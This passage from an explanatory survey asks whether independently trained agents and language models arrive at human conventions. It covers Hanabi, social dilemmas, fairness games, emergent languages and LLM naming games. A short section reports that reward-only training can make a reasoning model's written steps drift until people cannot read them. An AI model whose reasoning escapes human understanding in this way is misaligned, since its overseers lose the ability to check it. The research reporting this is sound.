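| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| Humans | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

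Higher levels appear to take bigger risks, yet they fail less often than level 1. Most of this comes from the rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable, which people also follow. When players immediately play a card their partner has just identified by colour, the gap is 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. In 11 of the 21 kinds of situation that Fukushima and Puphal compared, people had a larger gap than any level. In the other ten, the average difference between people and agents falls from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. On this evidence, agents with no human examples arrive at much of what people do in the common situations.

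The large exception is a family of hints about one card that mean the partner should play another. Human players call one such move the finesse. In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had pointed to, straight after a colour hint about a different card. Taken literally, the hints implied a 69.6 per cent chance of failure, but only 5.7 per cent of these plays failed. None of the five levels learned to use hints this way, and level 5 rarely gets into the situation.

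The human players learned the finesse from their community rather than working it out themselves. It isn't necessary for a high score, since Level 5 averages 24.16 points without it and these players average 18.52. The agents may lack it because of how they learn. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents trained with off-belief learning may be unable to use a hint about one card to convey something about another. Another kind of independent learner might find the finesse.

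The agents' own conventions are fairly replaceable. Preventing level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint lowered its score by about two points, and many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later. Its score fell by 5.8 points when it could not play cards that it knew only by colour. Blocking eight common types of play together led to a loss of 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the losses from blocking each one separately. The agents could apparently make up for losing one signal by relying on others.

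Reading too much into a partner's hints can be worse than taking them literally. When level 5 plays with level 1, it still treats colour hints as instructions to play, and 13.3 per cent of those plays fail, compared with about 1 per cent when it plays with a copy of itself. The pair scores 19.33, less than two level 1 agents score together. People seem to face the same problem. In games with three older programs, Fukushima and colleagues found that 14.4 per cent of people's plays failed when the program both gave and interpreted hints according to intent, compared with 34.4 per cent when it did neither.

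### Language models and the lamp

Two language models can choose opposite codes, even though they have learned from much of the same human text and so might be expected to share people's focal points. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models the game with the cat, the dog and the lamp. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then switched on the lamp to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, wrote that by natural convention the lamp meant "dog".

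GPT-5.2 did worse when it was told that its partner was a copy of itself, removing the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Otherwise it switched on the lamp for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Results for newer models are mixed. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when set to reason briefly but did so 74 per cent of the time when set to reason at length, while GPT-5.6 Sol never got above 11 per cent.

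Labels can also draw models away from the option with the highest payoff. Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs to play a variant of the lever game in which one lever had the highest payoff, 1.01, and another had a label mentioning a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Either rule would work if everyone used it, but the two models chose different ones. Alphabetical order, which many of the programs used as a code for the lamp, has a similar weakness, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German.

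With a short instruction to avoid any code that an equivalent code could replace, every pairing of four models solved the original game by removing the wall, which scored 5. But the same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version, where partners had time to establish a code by trial and error. Pairs of GPT-5.2 models averaged 83 points without the instruction but scored 50 with it, because they took the safe option every round.

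## Do self-taught agents arrive at human norms of cooperation and fairness?

Self-taught agents arrive at parts of human cooperation, such as hunting together and punishing rule-breakers, when these are rewarded, but there is little sign that they arrive at human fairness unaided. In the best-known experiments, researchers supplied either the concern for fairness or the rule that the agents learned to enforce. These experiments are still the closest evidence we have on whether independent learners would find moral norms. Hanabi is weaker evidence because partners share a score and never gain by letting each other down, and moral norms matter most when people can gain by breaking them.

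### Why selfish learners defect

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but greed or fear gives each person a reason not to cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
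| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises your payoff from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if they defect. Two selfish players will therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a general definition. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if

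R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The condition 2R > T + S means that players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives players two motives to defect, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S).

Another problem is that two learners starting from random play both learn to defect early on, because against a partner who chooses at random, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 2.5. After that, a learner that tries cooperating on its own gets 0 instead of 1.

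### When reciprocity pays

Repeated meetings can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects forever. Let γ be how much a point in the next round is worth to you now, as a fraction of a point in this round. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), and defecting from now on is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when γ ≥ 1/3.

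Players who care enough about the future can have a reason to reciprocate even if they have no built-in kindness. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, however patient both players are, so self-taught agents won't necessarily learn to reciprocate.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which cooperation is stable for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. It considers repeated meetings, reputation, changing environments and networks that limit who meets whom. Its main finding is that self-interested learners can learn to cooperate when they value future rewards over short-term temptation.

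Patience had the opposite effect in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, which used simple video games instead of a payoff table. In a game called Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only benefit is having the apples to oneself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if a removed rival stayed out for a long time, and less when there were plenty of apples. More patient agents were more aggressive, probably because chasing a rival away takes time and brings in more apples only later.

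Patience therefore favours cooperation if defectors can expect retaliation, but it also favours investing in an attack whose rewards come later. Leibo and colleagues' agents were poorly equipped to retaliate because their small networks responded only to what was currently in view and kept no record of who had attacked whom.

In the team's other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and both earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. The agents hunted together more often when the bonus for doing so was larger. The task rewarded cooperation but left its form open, and the agents found two ways to do it. Sometimes the wolves met first and then hunted as a pair, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

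Leibo and colleagues estimated payoff tables for Gathering and Wolfpack by matching cooperative and defecting agents against each other, and both games could produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, and larger networks are better at learning the harder behaviour. This is a reason to doubt that greater ability alone would make agents more cooperative.

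### Building in a dislike of inequality

Groups of people often share fisheries and maintain irrigation systems successfully, and one explanation is that many of us dislike unequal outcomes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built this dislike into agents and tested them in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games.

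The researchers adapted a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If player i earns rᵢ and there are N players, that player's satisfaction is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players. The number α measures how much a player minds having less than others, which is roughly envy, and β measures how much the player minds having more, which is roughly guilt. Hughes and colleagues tried various values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values, someone who has 10 apples while the other four have 6 each loses only 0.2 to guilt. Someone who has 6 while the others have 10 loses 20 to envy. In the video games, the formula compares recent rewards, and every agent can see how well the others have been doing.

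Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the water and the group collected many more apples. Envy didn't help there, but it worked well in Harvest, where even one envious agent among five could protect the apples by fining those who took too many. Each fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, so the group lost a great deal of its income to fines.

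Part of the benefit came from timing. An agent that strips a patch of apples suffers for it only much later, so it may never learn that the two are connected, whereas guilt or a fine from another agent comes almost at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the signal from the formula, the benefit disappeared.

The designers' choices account for much of this. In a smaller experiment, two agents sat in separate rooms, and one could press a button that changed how many apples the other had. Selfish agents never pressed it. Guilty agents gave apples away even when this left them with fewer, and envious agents destroyed a richer neighbour's apples for no gain. The agents' behaviour depended on which part of the formula the researchers had switched on. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

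Social dilemmas remain difficult for independent learners. In presenting *SocialJax*, a set of test games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) still describe them as a significant challenge. Some of the latest work seeks more practical ways to build in an inclination to cooperate. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), for instance, concerns agents that, unlike those of Hughes and colleagues, cannot observe one another's rewards. Such methods may well produce useful cooperation, but they can't show whether an agent would have developed a social preference without having one built in.

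### Pointless rules that help

Many human norms have little to do with sharing or harm. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if following it directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it doesn't. They take an example from studies of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men keep the arrows warm in smoke and decorate them only with dark feathers. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. But the rules matter to them, and the others mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers.

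Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces its important ones. In their simulation, members of a group meet in pairs. When a meeting involves an important rule, one member gains 1 if the other punishes violations and loses 1 otherwise. Members can therefore expect to gain from staying in the group if more than half of it are punishers. When a meeting involves a silly rule, nobody gains or loses directly, but members still find out whether they have met a punisher.

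Each group had 100 members, and 60 per cent of them were punishers. A member who has met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, and then meets two more non-punishers, lowers their estimate of the share of punishers only from 60 to 58 per cent. To simulate a loss of confidence, the researchers gave members past experience equivalent to meeting 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. The initial estimate is still 60 per cent, but meeting two non-punishers cuts it to 30, and members may then leave a sound group.

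After this shock, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 time steps if nine in ten of their interactions involved silly rules, and they kept an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, so that leaving was the right decision, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. However, silly rules had these benefits only if they were easy to enforce. If members were already confident about their group, silly rules were just a burden.

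The simulation fixed in advance who would punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents instead learned to punish from scratch. Eight agents at a time searched for berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and starting 100 time steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent got only 1 point per berry. Agents could also zap each other, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the game made a colour taboo, eating a berry of that colour gave the agent a mark that only others could see, and zapping a marked agent earned 15 points.

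With no taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it. When the berry was taboo, they learned first to punish offenders and then to avoid it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made them learn both faster. In the middle of training, groups with both taboos earned significantly more in total than groups with only the important one, even after the losses from extra punishment. Köster and colleagues explain that punishing is the same skill whatever the offence, so enforcing a pointless rule gives agents practice at enforcing an important one. Agents have to learn to comply with each rule separately.

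The agents in this experiment learned enforcement and obedience, but the researchers chose what to forbid and rewarded the agents for punishing violations. The agents would presumably have enforced a taboo on any other berry just as readily. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), says its failure to show the norms themselves emerging is a clear limitation.

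Silly rules are also useful for testing language models, whose training text already covers most human norms. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 made-up norms that are unlikely to appear in that text, such as writing more than 400 words. Nobody states the norm, so a model has to infer it from how a community behaves. The test separates learning a norm from remembering one, though the community still supplies the norm.

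### How much people differ

To judge whether agents arrive at human norms of fairness, we need to know how far people agree about what is fair. Researchers often study this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Among university students, the average offer is usually 40 to 45 per cent of the sum, and offers of 20 per cent are rejected about half the time.

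Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, with 564 pairs of players and stakes of at least a day's wages (*'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, 2005). The table shows six of the societies.

| Society | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
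| Gnau | Foraging and gardening | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane | Slash-and-burn farming | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga | Slash-and-burn farming | 26% | 1 of 21 |

The selfish prediction failed in every society. Fear of rejection can't fully explain people's generosity, because people in three of the societies still gave away 20 to 32 per cent on average in a version where the other player couldn't refuse. But societies varied widely in what they treated as a proper offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera offered more than half on average, and the Au and Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it.

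Average offers were higher in societies where people depended more on cooperating with non-relatives and where markets played a larger part in life. Together these factors accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between societies. But the fieldworkers ranked the societies on such factors by comparing notes, and the data can't show whether the factors caused the higher offers. Procedures also varied a little. The researcher who worked with the Aché explained the game by comparing it to their way of sharing meat, which may have encouraged equal splits. Still, when Joseph Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga and with students in Los Angeles, the Machiguenga offered 26 per cent on average and the students 48 per cent.

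The structure of the game helps explain why such different customs can last. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026) points out that a split is an equilibrium whenever the proposer offers exactly the least that the responder will accept, so both a 50–50 split and a much less equal one can be equilibria. People don't play these equilibria exactly, but local expectations matter. Most Machiguenga offers were below 30 per cent and responders accepted nearly all of them, whereas the Hadza rejected 9 of 21 offers of 20 per cent or less. A learner trained in one society could therefore do badly in another, much as a DORA program did among copies trained from a different seed.

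### What recurs and what varies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Their theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They tested it on accounts of 60 societies and concluded that everyone shares this moral code, according to Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*.

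If they are right, some moral norms may be nearly unavoidable for beings who have to live together. Reciprocity is the best candidate, since even selfish players can have reason to adopt it. Another candidate is some form of punishment for breaking norms. But Curry and colleagues describe the seven behaviours very broadly. Two societies can both approve of helping the group and disagree about who belongs to it, or both approve of dividing a disputed resource and disagree about the shares. They may also disagree about what to do when loyalty to relatives conflicts with deference to a chief. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that all societies have social norms but differ substantially in their rules for enforcing them.

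Such disagreements can hardly arise in the experiments with artificial agents. Hughes and colleagues' formula counts every other player equally, so the agents never have to work out who belongs to their group. It also compares only what the players receive, so an agent that spends its time cleaning the water has no greater claim to the apples than one that stays in the orchard.

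## Do machines that invent a language invent one like ours?

The languages machines invent usually work but lack much of the structure of human languages. They become more human-like when the machines face pressures that people face, such as the effort of producing long messages or the need for newcomers to learn the language. Both partners in these experiments are rewarded when the message gets through, so neither has the incentive to cheat that complicates fairness. But unlike partners in Hanabi, they start with symbols that have no literal meaning.

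### The signalling game

Most of the experiments use some version of the signalling game, which Lewis described in *Convention*. A sender sees an object and sends one or more symbols. A receiver sees the symbols but not the object, and has to act on them. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), for example, the receiver has to pick the object out of a set that also contains wrong answers, called distractors. Both players score if the receiver is right.

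Suppose there are two equally common objects, the sun and the moon, and two symbols, A and B. The table shows the average score that both players get.

| | Receiver takes A as sun, B as moon | Receiver takes A as moon, B as sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender uses A for sun, B for moon** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sender uses B for sun, A for moon** | 0 | 1 |

As with driving on the left or the right, either code works perfectly if both players use it. The players can also get stuck without a code. If the sender always sends A and the receiver always guesses the sun, they score ½, and neither can raise the score by changing strategy alone.

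There are 3,628,800 ways to give each of ten objects its own symbol from a set of ten, and every one works perfectly as a code, so we can't expect a machine to rediscover the English word for the sun. Human languages have different words for it too, but they share some structural features, and a machine could rediscover those.

### Building messages from parts

One such feature is compositionality, where the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. If you understand "red square" and "blue circle", you can understand "blue square" the first time you hear it.

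Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether this feature arises by itself. They used 64 objects, one for each combination of four shapes, four colours and four styles. One agent, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and got one back. The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

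| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three versions succeeded on every training object, but with 64 symbols the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. Such a code can't be used to describe an object that wasn't in the training set. With 12 answer symbols, enough for one per colour, shape and style, the agents still treated the two answers together as an arbitrary code, with 144 possible pairs to cover the 16 combinations that each task required.

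A compositional language appeared only in the most restricted version, in which Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and removed the answerer's memory. Without memory, the answerer couldn't tell the two rounds apart, so its symbols had to mean the same thing in both. One question always asked for the colour, and the answer "1" to that question always meant blue. Because the researchers introduced both restrictions in the same step, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

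Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, found that agents don't need a compositional language to talk about new objects. The researchers used objects with two to four attributes and up to 100 possible values for each, and held back 10 per cent of the combinations for testing. When there were enough different objects to learn from, the agents described the new combinations almost perfectly.

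The researchers then measured how compositional the languages were. One of their measures checks whether each position in a message is devoted to a single attribute, as in "yellow triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape:

(1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

Here L is the length of the message, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and H is that symbol's entropy. I is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another. For each position, a₁ is the attribute that has the most mutual information with the symbol, and a₂ is the runner-up. A perfectly orderly language scores 1. In one setting, languages with more than 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72. Only four of 141 settings showed a significant link between accuracy on new combinations and any of three measures of compositionality, which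 is about what chance would produce with three tests per setting at the 1 per cent level.

One of the successful languages used three symbols to describe two attributes. The third symbol alone let the receiver identify the first attribute 89 per cent of the time, and the second alone let it identify the other attribute 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but it resolved the remaining ambiguities when combined with either of the others. Human languages also use context to resolve ambiguous words, but they rely much more on regular structure.

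If compositionality isn't necessary for describing new things, it may have spread among people because it makes a language easier to learn. To test this, Chaabouni and colleagues froze trained senders and paired them with new receivers. The more compositional a language was, the faster the new receivers learned it, with correlations of up to 0.87, or about 0.35 when the new receiver had a different network design. But Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that a non-compositional language can be as easy to learn, or easier, depending on the task.

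Children hear only a small sample of the sentences they will eventually need. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes compositional structure as a balance between being simple enough to learn from few examples and expressive enough to distinguish everything. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which language models passed an invented language down through generations. At first, each signal stood for a whole object, and compositional structure developed over time. But these models had already been trained on human languages, so they may have drawn on that training.

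### Long words for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described this pattern, now called Zipf's law of abbreviation, and attributed it to people saving effort. Self-taught networks can do the reverse, giving common meanings longer messages. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019), a sender had to name 1,000 meanings using messages of up to 30 symbols. How often a meaning came up was inversely proportional to its frequency rank, roughly as with words in human languages, so the most common one made up 13 per cent of the total.

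The table shows average message lengths for an alphabet of 40 symbols, weighting each message by how often its meaning comes up. "Random typing" means hitting keys at random until the message ends.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic | 3.14 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Networks with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.40 |

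Without a length penalty, nearly all messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common meanings had the longest messages. Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the receiver networks, which even before training responded more distinctly to the long messages that trained senders used than to shorter codes. This made long messages easier to tell apart.

The researchers then made length costly by training the networks to minimise

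error + α × (message length),

where α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 0.5, common meanings got shorter messages than rare ones, as Zipf's law predicts, although the code was still less efficient than English. The penalty also made training fail more often, especially when it was large. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that researchers have also restored Zipf's law by giving the networks biases modelled on how people produce and understand speech.

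People behave like the networks when longer messages take no extra effort. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants preferred longer messages in this case because listeners could tell them apart more easily. When longer words take more effort, speakers therefore seem almost forced to keep common words short, but a learner that doesn't face this extra effort has no reason to do so.

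### Naming colours

Colour words are the best example of machines and people arriving at similar languages. Languages divide up colours differently, but all of them involve a trade-off, because having more colour words lets speakers be more precise but makes the language more complex.

The trade-off can be written as minimising

I(M; W) − β I(U; W), with β ≥ 1.

W is the word, U is the actual colour, and M is the speaker's idea of the colour, which is slightly vague and covers neighbouring shades. I(M; W) measures the language's complexity, I(U; W) measures its accuracy, and β sets how much accuracy counts. The best language for each β lies on a curve that marks the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. A language with one word for everything lies at one end of the curve, with zero complexity and zero accuracy. A language with a separate word for each of 330 colours lies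 at the other end and would have a complexity of log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits.

*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) compared networks' colour-naming systems with those of languages in the World Color Survey, which recorded names for 330 colour chips in 110 non-industrialised societies. One network, the sender, saw a chip and sent one of 1,024 words to another, the receiver, which had to choose between that chip and a distractor. The networks were rewarded only when the receiver chose correctly.

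The networks' languages were very close to the curve, as human languages are, and in much the same narrow part of it. Their complexities were between about 0.8 and 2.8 bits, enough information to choose among roughly two to seven equally common words. The game being easy doesn't fully explain these low complexities. In one version, the best pair of networks chose correctly 98.8 per cent of the time with a complexity of 2.68 bits, whereas a clustering method that never failed needed at least 3.75 bits.

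Chaabouni and colleagues think the languages were efficient because the networks had to send one distinct word at a time. When the researchers let the sender transmit blends of words during training, the languages became more complex and eventually inefficient. Networks without human bodies also developed efficient colour words, so people's limited energy and memory can't be the only explanation for them. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) also got nearly optimal languages from a different game, in which the receiver had to reconstruct the colour from the word alone. The amount of noise in the channel affected how complex those languages became.

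However, Chaabouni and colleagues encoded the colours in a system designed to approximate human vision, so colours that look similar to people were also similar in the networks' input. Two languages can also be equally efficient with different categories. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, randomly generated 800 artificial colour vocabularies, all close to the curve. By their measure, 38 per cent were clearly unlike any language in the survey, yet these tended to be more efficient than the human ones.

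Carlsson and colleagues then looked for a process that would favour human categories. In each generation, a new sender learned from 300 examples produced by the previous one, and a new receiver learned from the new sender. The two then played a communication game and adjusted their language before passing it on. This continued for up to 250 generations.

When the process started from efficient vocabularies unlike any human one, it reduced their average distance to the nearest human language from 0.38 to 0.25, where 0 means identical categories. Learning across generations without the game made the languages too simple, and about 6 per cent ended up with a single word for all colours. Playing the game for a single generation often made them too complex. The simulation matched human languages best when it combined the two, much as people both talk to one another and teach their children.

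Languages with only three colour words are especially informative because the human ones differ from the theoretical optimum. Most of the simulated three-word languages resembled the human ones, and a smaller group resembled the optimum, which no surveyed human language uses. Cultural transmission may therefore lead people and machines to the same slightly worse solution because that solution is easier to reach.

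More direct pressure also works. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, trained agents to maximise

λ_U × (task score) − λ_I × (misunderstanding) − λ_C × (complexity),

where misunderstanding is the difference between what the speaker meant and what the listener reconstructed, and the λs are weights. The average distance from a human language to the nearest artificial one was 0.15 with this method and 0.42 for agents that sent single symbols and were trained only on the task. Part of the improvement may come from having more languages to match, because Tucker and colleagues gradually raised the complexity penalty to produce a whole spectrum of them.

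### Drifting away from English

Agents that start with a human language may not keep it. Developers often train a system on human text and then reward it for completing a task. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal et al., 2020) describes how such agents slowly lose the grammar and meanings they started with, a problem called language drift. This can happen because, as in the signalling game, a speaker and listener who adapt together earn the full reward for any code they share, whether or not it is English.

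Keeping the language grammatical doesn't stop it from drifting. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied agents that translated a text into an intermediate language and then into a third. Rewarding intermediate text that was likely under a language model reduced the drift somewhat, but the words still lost their connection to the original meaning. According to *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), the most severe kind of drift affects how a pair uses language, because two agents that learn together can develop habits that no human listener shares.

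In one remedy from that study, a language model trained on human text generated several possible messages, and the task reward was used only to choose among them. Lu and colleagues instead copied the agent, trained the copy briefly on the task, and then had the original imitate it, repeating this many times. Their method both improved task performance and reduced drift. Both approaches limit how far the reward can move the language from its starting point, much like the penalty on unusual moves that kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy.

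Drift has become a practical concern for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines training that rewards only a correct final answer. Training on human examples penalises a model for departing from their wording, but this kind of reward does not directly constrain the reasoning text, so a model can do well even if people cannot understand its reasoning. The text can become ungrammatical or occasionally illegible, and familiar terms can take on new meanings.

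### Language models that settle on a name

Groups of language models can also settle on shared names. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions but wasn't told about a wider group.

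Every group settled on a single letter. Each was made up of copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. Groups of every model except the oldest Llama agreed within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups didn't choose letters purely at random. When the whole alphabet was available, they always chose "A", because individual agents already preferred it. But groups also favoured particular letters even when individual agents had no measurable preference at the start. With only Q and M available, a Llama 3.1 agent without any history picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with a coin toss. After one round in which it picked M and its partner picked Q, and a second in which it picked Q and its partner picked M, it picked M next 84.8 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it picked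 Q next 45.1 per cent of the time. The two figures would have been the same if the agent had treated the letters as interchangeable.

Researchers therefore can't rule out bias by testing first choices alone. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studies the naming game in groups where agents meet only their neighbours. It checked its ten letters for bias with 2,000 prompts to agents that had no memory. This test would detect a preference like the one for "A", but not one that appears only after a few interactions.

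Once a group had agreed on a letter, agents that kept using another one could sometimes get the group to switch. The proportion needed ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In comparable experiments with people, it was about 25 per cent. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends this work to larger groups with simulations based on the models' recorded choices, because querying a live model for every interaction would take too much computing power.

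Critics doubt that these conventions emerged spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the game's rules and tested what they recognised. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge. The models may simply have been reproducing what their training data contained about such games.

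Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models thought they were playing against a single partner. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group might never have agreed. Knowing the theory also doesn't determine which letter a model chooses, or explain why a small minority can overturn an established choice.

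That is a good reply to the charge that the models were just repeating a known result. But the models all learned from human text, which describes coordination and uses some letters much more than others, so they aren't independent learners. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, so its members shared any quirks from training. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new kind of game, but they doubt that even this would settle the matter without strict control over the training data.

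## Do neural networks arrive at the same internal representations, and at ours?

Separately trained neural networks group things in broadly similar ways, and people would recognise many of the groups. The networks agree much less about finer distinctions, and tiny changes to an image can break their agreement with people. The language models in the naming game scored points by matching each other, but nothing rewards two image networks for organising pictures alike. Any similarity between them must therefore come from the data, the task or the design of the networks.

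### Comparing two networks

A network's representation of a picture is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. Two networks may hold the same information in different parts of their lists, so we learn little by comparing the lists number by number. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) instead compares which items each network represents as similar. This method works even when one network processes photographs and the other their captions.

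Their main measure is called mutual nearest neighbours. For each item i, let A(i) be the k items closest to it in the first network and B(i) the k items closest to it in the second. The score for n items is the average overlap,

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

Suppose two networks each place five things on a line. The picture network arranges them mostly by colour, and the text network arranges them by category. The table uses k = 2.

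| Item | Position in picture network | Position in text network | Nearest two in picture network | Nearest two in text network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 0 | 0 | apple, fire engine | apple, banana | 1 |
| Apple | 1 | 1 | cherry, fire engine | cherry, banana | 1 |
| Fire engine | 3 | 7 | apple, cherry | school bus, banana | 0 |
| Banana | 7 | 3 | school bus, fire engine | apple, cherry | 0 |
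| School bus | 8 | 8 | banana, fire engine | fire engine, banana | 2 |

The networks share four of a possible ten neighbours, so the score is 0.4. This is below the level expected by chance, k/(n − 1), which is 0.5 here.

The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items. Let K(i, j) be the dot product of the first network's lists for items i and j, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Let L(i, j) be the same for the second network. After subtracting averages from both tables, which the bars indicate, the formula is

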